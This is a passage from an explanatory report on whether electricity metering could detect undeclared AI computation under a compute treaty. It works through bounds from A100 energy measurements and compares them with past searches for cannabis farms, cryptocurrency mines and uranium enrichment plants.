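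H ≤ [D × (d(high) − d(low)) + overhead(high) − overhead(low)] ÷ c(low)

The result is easier to use as a share of the machine's capacity, the number of operations it could do in the declared format if it ran flat out for the whole period. If the declared work uses a share h of that capacity, then:

hidden share ≤ h × (d(high) − d(low)) ÷ c(low) + b

Here b is the uncertainty about overhead, converted into the share of capacity that the same energy could pay for.

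Hidden work also needs time on the chips. The declared work leaves at most a share 1 − h of the period free, which gives a second limit:

hidden share ≤ (1 − h) × γ

γ is the speed of the hidden work's number format relative to that of the declared work's format, so it equals 1 if both use the same format. The verifier can rule out any hidden computing above the smaller of the two limits.

For example, suppose the declared work uses half the capacity, each declared operation takes between 0.8 and 1.2 units of energy, and a hidden operation takes at least 0.8. If the slack in the overhead is worth 0.05 of capacity, the energy limit is:

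0.5 × (1.2 − 0.8) ÷ 0.8 + 0.05 = 0.30

The free time would allow hidden work equal to 0.50 of capacity, so the lower limit, set by energy, applies. At a site with 1,000 chips, the verifier could not rule out hidden work equal to 300 chips running at full load. The table varies only the share of capacity that the operator declares.

| Declared share of capacity | Energy limit | Time limit | Hidden share the verifier cannot exclude |
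|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1.00 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |

As the declared work grows, the energy it needed becomes more uncertain, which leaves room to hide more computing, but less time remains to do it. These two limits meet at 0.37, which is the worst case. Because the operator decides how much work to declare, a verifier who wants a guarantee for every case has to quote this figure.

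### What the A100 measurements give

For their main result, Kimpson and colleagues assume the verifier can confirm that the declared work used 16-bit numbers. This narrows its energy use to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation. Of the hidden operations they measured, those on 8-bit numbers used the least energy, with a minimum of 0.51 picojoules each. The A100 is rated to do 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit, so γ is 2. The chip's idle power ranged from about 63 to 96 watts, depending mainly on what it had just been doing. The researchers allowed for a 5% meter error at each end, which widened the range from 33 watts to 41.

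With these values, the worst case is when the declared work uses 42% of capacity and the hidden share is (1 − 0.42) × 2 = 1.16. The share exceeds 1 only because it counts fast 8-bit operations against the chip's slower 16-bit capacity. At this point the energy and time limits are equal, so the verifier can rule out no more with the meter than from the free time alone.

The 1.16 figure is a cautious upper limit. It assumes that every unknown takes its worst value at once, which may be impossible on a real chip, and that the chip reaches its published top speeds. The figure falls to 0.91 with the speeds the researchers achieved, and to 0.66 if the verifier can assume that the hidden work used 16-bit numbers. The researchers consider this assumption reasonable for training a leading model, but it is less safe for a group that mostly runs a downloaded model, since inference often works well with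 8-bit numbers.

Pairs of ten-second runs tested how much undeclared work could pass in practice. Both runs in a pair did the same declared work and used nearly the same energy, but one also did undeclared work. The largest amount of undeclared work that passed the energy test used 0.41 of the chip's capacity, while the declared work used about 0.22. The formula allows up to 0.72 at that level of declared work, more than the chip achieved in the tests. The true worst case for this chip therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16, and even 0.41 is too much for the meter to be a sufficient check by itself.

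### Re-running the declared work

Most of the uncertainty behind the worst case of 1.16 is about how much energy the declared work needed. A verifier with the operator's program and data could repeat the work on trusted chips and measure the energy directly. The range from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules would then shrink to one value, plus a small allowance for differences between the two sets of machines. With an allowance of 0.05 picojoules, the worst case would fall from 1.16 to 0.34.

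That allowance is an assumption. Measurements on three more A100s agreed to within 2% to 3%, and using that spread instead would give a slightly better result, 0.29 to 0.32. A difference of 0.2 picojoules, which the researchers use to represent chips from another manufacturer, would give about 0.54.

Re-running helps only if the verifier also knows the clock speed at which the operator's chips ran, because supply voltage changes with clock speed. Without it, the worst case stays at about 1. The chips could report their own speed, the facility could set a fixed speed by policy, or an antenna beside the machines might detect the speed from their radio emissions. Kimpson and colleagues say none of these methods is ready for use.

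The researchers' lowest limit, 0.059, depends on two further assumptions. In the main result, the operations that use the least energy multiply zeros, which accomplishes nothing. When the researchers ran part of a real language model on real text, each extra operation used at least 2.53 picojoules, about five times as much. Assuming that hidden work uses at least that much energy per operation lowers the limit to 0.071. Also assuming that the chips were busy throughout the period lowers it to 0.059, because busy chips could not have had the low overhead of a cold machine.

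| What the verifier knows or assumes | Hidden share not excluded | Operations a year at 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy and the declared number format | 1.16 | 3.7 × 10^25 |
| Also the cost of the declared work, from re-running it at a known clock speed | 0.34 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Also that hidden work costs as much as the tested language model | 0.071 | 2.2 × 10^24 |
| Also that the chips were busy throughout | 0.059 | 1.9 × 10^24 |

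The last column applies the A100 results to 1,000 H100s with a capacity of 10^15 operations per second each, so it shows only the rough scale. Even the lowest figure is nearly twice the 10^24 operations at which the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would ban a training run. A normal-looking energy reading therefore could not show that a one-megawatt site had obeyed the ban.

The figures below 0.34 also need more caution than 0.34 itself. Re-running gives the verifier new information about the declared work, but the 0.071 figure relies on an assumption about hidden work that nobody has seen. The researchers tested only two arrangements of one model's layer, and they do not claim that all useful computation uses as much energy. All the measurements come from single A100s and rely on the chip's own energy counter. Extending the calculation to a building full of chips, each with its own free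 time, remains an open problem.

### Checking that the declared work ran

All these limits assume that the declared work took place. If it didn't, the energy the verifier had allowed for it could have gone to something else. Re-running the work can test whether it took place, as well as measure how much energy it uses. Scher and Thiergart describe a registry in which the operator records each job in enough detail for part of it to be repeated. A data centre trusted by both sides would re-run that part and compare the results. Ideally, it would report only whether they matched.

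An operator might still write the records afterwards. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that the verifier capture all data entering and leaving the data centre and store a timestamped hash, a short code computed from the data. The operator would later have to show that the declared jobs match the recorded traffic. This method would cover only the cluster under observation.

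*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a check that combines re-running with power measurements. Trusted chips would repeat samples of the declared work, and the verifier would check that all the declared jobs add up to the total computing estimated from the meters. Predicting how much power a given job should draw and recognising code or data designed to fool a partial re-run are both still unsolved problems. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could probably get around these checks until researchers make substantial progress on such problems.

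### Access or a better meter

A more accurate meter would barely change the main result, because the formula's only allowance for measurement error is a 5% margin on the idle readings. Removing that margin would lower the figure from 1.16 to about 1.13, while re-running the declared work at a known clock speed lowers it to 0.34.

A meter that takes more frequent readings might rule out more hidden computing. Real chips can't change their power use in arbitrary ways, so a moment-to-moment record probably contains information that total energy use does not. Nobody has calculated how much this would narrow the range of possible hidden computing.

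A meter at the edge of the site also records cooling and losses in the power equipment, which the A100 measurements leave out. If the verifier's estimate of the site's PUE (its total electricity use divided by that of its computing equipment) could be off by 0.1, a chip drawing 370 watts would have another 37 watts of uncertain overhead. That would raise the 0.059 to about 0.1. A meter beside the chips would avoid most of this problem, but someone would have to enter the facility to install it.

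An inspector can also count the chips and check that all the power entering the building passes through the meter. Both checks affect the result because the formula gives hidden work as a share of known capacity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates physical inspection as possible with current means, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. A meter can record energy use between visits. If the energy total is too high, inspectors still have to find out why. Kimpson compares an alarm from his chip monitor to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an inquiry and may have an innocent explanation.

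Access to internal records could be as useful as access to the building. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log the chip-hours, user and purpose of every job and let an outside auditor check the logs. They estimate that with extra safeguards the error could be about 6%, even if a company tried to mislead the auditor. The similarity to the 0.059 is a coincidence, because the 6% is a judgement about auditing, not a measurement of a chip.

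Governments may refuse this much access. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes the 1963 nuclear test-ban talks, when seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three, partly because inspections can also be used for spying. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests. Re-running AI work raises the same difficulty, since Scher and Thiergart expect that the code could be among a government's most sensitive secrets.

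A private group has less power to refuse, because a court can order a search. Police can then examine the computers directly, but old electricity bills may still help if the group has deleted its records. A site that averaged one megawatt for a year used about 3.2 × 10^13 joules. At 2.53 picojoules per operation, that is enough for at most 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Newer chips or operations that use less energy could raise the total several times, so the bills would make a 10^26-operation training run unlikely but could not rule out one of 10^24.

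## What past searches through electricity use have found

Nobody has publicly reported finding a hidden AI project through its electricity use. But investigators have used electricity use to look for hidden indoor cannabis farms, cryptocurrency mines and uranium enrichment plants.

### Sacramento's lists of heavy users

Indoor cannabis needs strong lamps, and growers usually need air conditioning to remove the heat. A house full of plants can therefore use several times as much electricity as its neighbours. DEA's *Final Defendant In Sacramento County Indoor Marijuana Cultivation Scheme Sentenced* (2016) describes a Californian case that began when investigators learned of abnormally high power use at one house. They saw a real estate agent travelling there often, obtained a warrant, and found 867 plants in January 2013.

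About a year later, a Sacramento police captain arranged to search for such houses in bulk, with help from the local utility, the Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD). The City of Sacramento's *Opposition to Petition for Writ of Mandate* (2025), a court filing that defends the programme, sets out the procedure that the police used from July 2023:

1. About every three months, a civilian police employee asked SMUD for all the households in certain ZIP codes that had used at least 2,800 kilowatt-hours in the previous month.
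2. The employee removed addresses outside the city and returned the list.
3. SMUD picked out the households whose use followed a 12-hour or 18-hour cycle. Growers typically light young plants for 18 hours a day and mature ones for 12.
4. Police officers received the short list. They usually sent a warning letter to households below 8,000 kilowatt-hours and investigated those above it.

The threshold of 2,800 kilowatt-hours a month is an average load of 3.8 kilowatts, about three times that of an average American home. In October 2023, 4,800 households in the city exceeded it, far too many for the police to investigate. Only four of them also had a daily cycle that matched the lighting schedule, and those four made up the October list. The next three lists had nine, six and nine names.

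The city reports that 97% of the 575 search warrants based on SMUD's data between 2018 and 2023 led police to seize illegal plants. This overstates the accuracy of SMUD's lists, because officers investigated each address and persuaded a judge before searching it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that sued SMUD and the city, says SMUD gave police more than 33,000 tips about heavy users over a decade. At the 2018–2023 rate, the city's police would have made about 960 searches in ten years, or one for every 34 tips. The true ratio is uncertain because some tips went to other agencies and some households probably appeared on several lists. The warrants' success rate also doesn't measure how many farms the lists missed.

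According to EFF, the threshold fell from 7,000 kilowatt-hours a month in 2014 to 2,800 in 2023. The city attributes the drop to growers' more efficient technology. A lower threshold catches more ordinary households. One SMUD analyst admitted to having used 3,500 kilowatt-hours in a month.

A very small AI project in a house could exceed the same threshold. The ten H100s that Byrnes expects researchers to use would consume 7,300 to 9,500 kilowatt-hours a month if they ran continuously. The house would have been on Sacramento's first list, but SMUD would then have removed it because its electricity use would not follow a lighting schedule. A search designed for AI would have to look for steady use instead, which has many more innocent causes. Ten H100s in a shop or a small factory would not look like heavy use, and a single gaming PC in an ordinary home would stay below the threshold.

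### Households that the lists got wrong

Alfonso Nguyen, a college counsellor in Sacramento County, has a spinal injury that prevents his body from regulating its temperature, so he has to run heat pumps or air conditioning almost constantly. He also charges an electric wheelchair at home. In May 2020 two sheriff's deputies came to his gate, told him that the local utility, SMUD, had reported his high electricity use, and accused him of growing cannabis. According to *Declaration of Alfonso Nguyen in Support of Petition for Writ of Mandate* (Nguyen, 2025), one deputy put a hand on his holstered gun, and the deputies threatened to return with a warrant and arrest Nguyen. A few years earlier, deputies had pushed their way in without a warrant and found nothing.

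A search for hidden AI might be even more likely to flag a household like Nguyen's, because heating or cooling that runs almost constantly draws power more steadily than lamps that switch off every night.

Follow-up checks should have cleared such households but were often weak. CapRadio, Sacramento's public radio station, reviewed more than 40 search warrant applications from 2018 and 2019. Dozens described very little surveillance of the house, and one described no in-person surveillance. Some officers cited bars on the front windows as a sign of a cannabis farm, while one cited the absence of bars. If either observation counts as evidence, checking for bars adds no information to the meter reading.

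Electricity records also identify a building and an account holder, who may not be responsible for what happens there. The city issued more than $100 million in fines from 2017 and collected only about 10% of that. Many of the fines went to landlords who said that their tenants had deceived them. One landlord, a retired bus driver whose lease prohibited illegal drug activity, was fined more than $137,000. The city eventually settled, paying him $45,000 and covering $650,000 of legal fees. An investigator who traced an AI facility to a rented warehouse likewise could not assume that the owner was responsible.

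Prejudice can also affect which names people choose from a long list. EFF quotes notes in which SMUD analysts cited residents' Asian ethnicity as a reason for suspicion. Its lawsuit also alleged that a police officer removed non-Asian names from one of SMUD's lists, and that owners with recognisably Asian names received 86% of the penalties in the first two years. SMUD denied any wrongdoing.

### What American courts allow

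In its *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026), the Sacramento County Superior Court ruled for Nguyen and another customer against SMUD. The judge found that SMUD had broken a state confidentiality law by answering regular police requests for customer data from whole ZIP codes. SMUD had drafted the request form and preprinted the claim of an "ongoing investigation" on it. The judge ordered SMUD to stop providing such data unless a real investigation is under way.

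The Electronic Frontier Foundation reports that the judge reasoned that police aren't conducting an investigation when they regularly ask for everyone's data in the hope of finding an unreported crime. But she rejected the claims against the city and its police chief, and the claim that SMUD had violated the state constitution's ban on unreasonable searches. California law still lets a utility release a customer's records under a court order or for a real investigation. So police who learned from a chip seller that 100 AI chips had gone to one address could probably get that address's electricity records if they had a crime to investigate, but police could not routinely ask for a list of every steady load in the city.

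The main limit on thermal cameras comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kyllo v. United States* (2001). In January 1992, two federal agents scanned a house in Florence, Oregon, with a thermal camera and found that the garage roof and one wall were unusually warm. A judge issued a warrant based on the scan, utility bills and tips from informants, and agents found more than 100 cannabis plants. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the scan was itself a search. Police normally need a warrant before they use a device that isn't in general public use to learn details of a home that they could otherwise learn only by entering it.

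The justices said that an industrial complex does not have the same protection as a home. The Court had earlier allowed enhanced aerial photography of a chemical company's site. Police would therefore have a stronger case for scanning a warehouse without a warrant than for scanning a house, though *Kyllo* did not decide that question. Thermal cameras are also much more common now than in 2001, so police might argue that the cameras are in general public use.

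In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), the Seventh Circuit ruled that the city's electricity utility was conducting a search when it collected readings from smart meters, even though nobody entered the home. The Illinois city had replaced meters that staff usually read once a month with ones that record consumption every 15 minutes, and it kept the data for up to three years. The judges accepted that such readings could show when people sleep, eat or leave the house, and what appliances they own.

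The judges also ruled that this search was reasonable, because utility staff collected the data to run the grid and the city had promised not to give it to the police without a warrant or court order. They warned that they might decide differently if a city took readings more often or gave the police easier access. A search for AI training would probably involve both, since detecting the training cadence takes at least two readings a second. But the ruling is about homes, and a company that occupies a warehouse would have a weaker claim to privacy.

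### Cryptocurrency mining after China's ban

A cryptocurrency mine resembles a hidden AI facility much more closely than a cannabis farm does, because its electricity load is as steady as the AI facility's. Bitcoin miners run specialised chips that make enormous numbers of guesses, and the network pays whoever finds a guess that meets its rule. The hashrate is the speed of guessing.

China had about half of the world's Bitcoin mining before it banned mining in 2021, according to The Block's *New data confirm that many Bitcoin miners kept operating in China*. Rauchs (2021), in *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus*, reports that China's share was already falling sharply before the government began its crackdown in June. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research group at the University of Cambridge, estimated the share at zero in July and August. In September,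 China's hashrate (the number of guesses its miners make each second) jumped to 30.47 exahashes a second, or 30.47 × 10^18 guesses, according to Forkast. By January 2022, China had 21.11% of the world's hashrate, second only to the United States with 37.84%, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022).

More recent figures are lower, but mining continues. Hashrate Index, a mining data service, put China's share at about 14% in October 2025, more than four years after the ban.

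The September figure implies a very large electrical load. Mining machines of that period used roughly 30 to 100 joules for each trillion guesses, so the chips alone would have drawn:

30.47 million trillion guesses per second × 30 to 100 joules ≈ 0.9 to 3 gigawatts

At least 900 hidden AI facilities of one megawatt each would draw that much. China's large state-owned grid companies had every customer's meter readings, yet a gigawatt or more of banned cryptocurrency mining was still running a few months after the crackdown began. The ban and the meter readings were not enough to end the mining, though the estimate doesn't show how hard local officials and utilities looked for it.

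Cambridge found the miners through data from mining pools, not electricity records. Most miners join these pools, which combine their guessing and share the rewards, and some pools told Cambridge where their members' connections seemed to come from. The South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year* reports that miners apparently used servers abroad to hide their location until they felt safe. This would explain why China's estimated share rose from zero to a fifth so quickly, since installing a gigawatt of machines takes longer than a month. The estimate of zero was therefore probably wrong.

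An AI project might be harder to find this way because, unlike a mine, it doesn't have to report its work to an outside pool every few seconds. But miners can divide their machines among many small buildings without earning less, whereas chips that train one model together work better at a single site. The Chinese figures are good evidence that many small computing sites can survive a ban, but weaker evidence about one site of several megawatts, because nobody knows how the surviving mines divided their load.

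### How the EIA counted American mines

The US government has struggled to measure even legal cryptocurrency mining. *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (U.S. Energy Information Administration, 2024) estimated that mining probably used between 0.6% and 2.3% of the country's electricity, an average load of 2.7 to 10.5 gigawatts. The highest estimate is almost four times the lowest.

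The EIA identified 137 mining sites in 21 states, most of them in Texas, Georgia and New York, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). It combined Cambridge's estimates with data on the individual sites. The sites' combined capacity is about 2.2% of the national load, close to the top of the EIA's range. The sites averaged 75 megawatts, far larger than the AI facility that a small group would probably build. This shows that a government can list many large computing sites whose owners mostly operate in the open, but it is little evidence that a government could find smaller ones whose owners want to stay hidden.

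According to JD Supra, the EIA said that cryptocurrency mines are hard to pick out among millions of electricity customers, and that miners can quickly move their machines to places with cheaper power. The first problem applies equally to AI. The second should matter less for AI training, because a group that moves its chips has to interrupt its work and find another building with enough power and cooling.

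The EIA then planned an emergency survey to collect data directly from the miners every month from February to July 2024. Earthjustice's *Cryptocurrency Miners Need to Report their Energy Use* describes how the EIA discontinued the survey after several mining companies sued. The agency turned instead to a slower process of public comment. It has since proposed a yearly survey of data centres, which could meet similar resistance.

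### Stolen electricity and paid-for electricity

Utilities find many hidden mines and cannabis farms because the people running them steal electricity. Someone who bypasses the meter may have a perfectly normal bill, but the utility still has to deliver the power. If it also measures the supply to the whole street, it can compare the two:

unexplained energy = energy delivered to the street − energy billed to customers − normal losses in the wires

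Suppose a street has 20 houses that each use 900 kilowatt-hours a month, and somebody installs computers that draw 10 kilowatts around the clock. The computers add 7,300 kilowatt-hours a month. The table leaves out losses in the wires.

| | Before | Computers on stolen power | Computers on paid-for power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered to the street | 18,000 kWh | 25,300 kWh | 25,300 kWh |
| Billed to customers | 18,000 kWh | 18,000 kWh | 25,300 kWh |
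| Unexplained | 0 | 7,300 kWh | 0 |

Electricity theft leaves a gap between the power supplied and the power billed that legitimate use can't explain, so a utility can detect it without knowing what the power is for. The utility also has a strong reason to look, because it is losing money. Sacramento News & Review's *Power play* describes two raids on cannabis farms after the local utility, SMUD, flagged the houses for suspected theft with six-figure losses. A paying customer leaves no such gap, and the utility gains from the extra sales.

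Malaysia has carried out one of the largest searches for cryptocurrency mines that steal electricity. Its energy ministry reported in November 2025 that the national utility, Tenaga Nasional, had found 13,827 premises using electricity illegally for mining since 2020. The losses came to about 4.6 billion ringgit ($1.1 billion), or roughly $80,000 per premises. The utility has been installing smart meters at local substations to compare the electricity it supplies with the amount recorded by customers' meters.

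Kuwait's search is closer to the problem of finding a facility that pays for its electricity, because household electricity there is so heavily subsidised that a cryptocurrency miner can profit without stealing it. During power shortages in spring 2025, the authorities raided homes in the Al-Wafrah area, where the electricity ministry said miners were using about 100 houses. Some of these houses drew up to 20 times as much power as a normal home. The ministry reported that the area's electricity use fell by 55% after the raids, which is good evidence that the mines accounted for much of the load.

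The Kuwaiti search had an advantage over a search for an AI project in a business district, because a house that uses 20 times the normal amount of electricity needs an explanation, whereas a commercial building that draws a megawatt may be a cold store. A group that put its chips in a house would therefore be easy to find this way, but could escape notice if it put them in a warehouse.

A private AI project also has much less reason to steal electricity than a cryptocurrency mine. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, an H100 that draws 1.3 kilowatts uses about $1,140 of electricity a year. The chip and its share of the building cost about $9,500 a year when spread over four years, so electricity is only about 11% of the total. For most miners, it is the largest running cost. The thousands of mines found in Malaysia are therefore a poor guide to how many AI facilities a utility would find if those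 facilities paid for their electricity.

Electricity use can still help expose a false declaration if the searcher has both the operator's claim and the meter reading. Wasil and colleagues give the example of economists who suspected China of exaggerating its economic growth because electricity use had grown more slowly than the official figures implied. Similarly, a tenant who told the landlord that a warehouse held furniture would raise suspicion by using a megawatt, but the same reading would not obviously conflict with a claim to be running an ordinary data centre.

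### Uranium enrichment and the vanishing signal

Uranium enrichment once used so much electricity that intelligence agencies could study it through the power grid. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that bombs and most reactors depend on, and an enrichment plant raises that share. Engineers measure the work this takes in separative work units (SWU). The older method, gaseous diffusion, pumps uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers and uses about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU, compared with about 50 for a modern plant that spins the gas in centrifuges.

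Enriching enough uranium for one simple bomb takes roughly 5,000 SWU. The table compares that with the capacity of France's former diffusion plant, about 10.8 million SWU a year.

| Work done in a year | Average load with diffusion | Average load with centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 SWU | 1.4 MW | 29 kW |
| 10.8 million SWU | 3,100 MW | 62 MW |

In the first row, switching from diffusion to centrifuges reduces the load from slightly more than a shopping mall's to about a quarter of a grocery store's. Early centrifuges were less efficient than modern ones, so a first covert plant would use more power than this, but still far less than a diffusion plant. Nobody would have built a diffusion plant as small as the one in the first row, because the method needs so many stages. The real plants drew hundreds or thousands of megawatts and needed power stations and transmission lines large enough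 to supply them.

In 1958, American intelligence used a photograph in a Soviet magazine to estimate how much power was reaching secret nuclear plants in the Urals. The photograph showed the control room for the region's power grid, with a diagram of the network on the wall. An engineer from a Boston electricity company helped the CIA interpret the diagram and make the estimate. The method worked because enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion took an enormous amount of electricity and the analysts already had some idea where the plants were.

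According to public accounts, secret centrifuge programs were discovered mainly by means other than electricity records. An Iranian opposition group exposed the plant at Natanz in 2002. In 2003, investigators following a network of illegal suppliers stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. The United States, Britain and France announced in 2009 that their intelligence services had found a second Iranian plant, inside a mountain at Fordow. In 2010, North Korea showed visiting American scientists its plant at Yongbyon, which few outsiders had known about.

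A large load doesn't guarantee discovery either. In the 1980s Iraq enriched uranium with powerful electromagnets, a method from the Second World War that uses a great deal of electricity. Foreign governments largely missed the programme until after the 1991 Gulf War, when a defector described it and inspectors found the equipment. Those governments hadn't expected anyone to revive such an old method. Someone who searches only for the chips and training methods that leading AI companies use could similarly miss a project that uses different ones.

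The closest parallel with AI is the effect of efficiency. Centrifuges cut the electricity needed for enrichment about fiftyfold. If AI methods become three to six times more efficient each year, the computation needed for a given capability will fall by that much in two to three and a half years. A load threshold that would detect a project today could therefore miss an equally capable one before the decade ends, much as Sacramento's first threshold would have missed growers with more efficient lamps.

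People who prefer to track chips can point to the Libyan case, because centrifuges need specialised parts that few companies make. Wasil and colleagues suggest using customs records similarly, to look for AI chip imports that exceed what a region's declared facilities need. This should work better for detecting a country's imports than one group's purchase of a few hundred chips from a domestic seller.

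But the two kinds of efficiency affect the supply trail differently. A government that switched from diffusion to centrifuges needed less electricity but had to obtain thousands of precisely made machines. A group that copies a better training method needs both less electricity and fewer chips, so its power use and its purchases become harder to notice. More efficient chips are closer to the centrifuge case, because the group still has to buy them from one of a few manufacturers.
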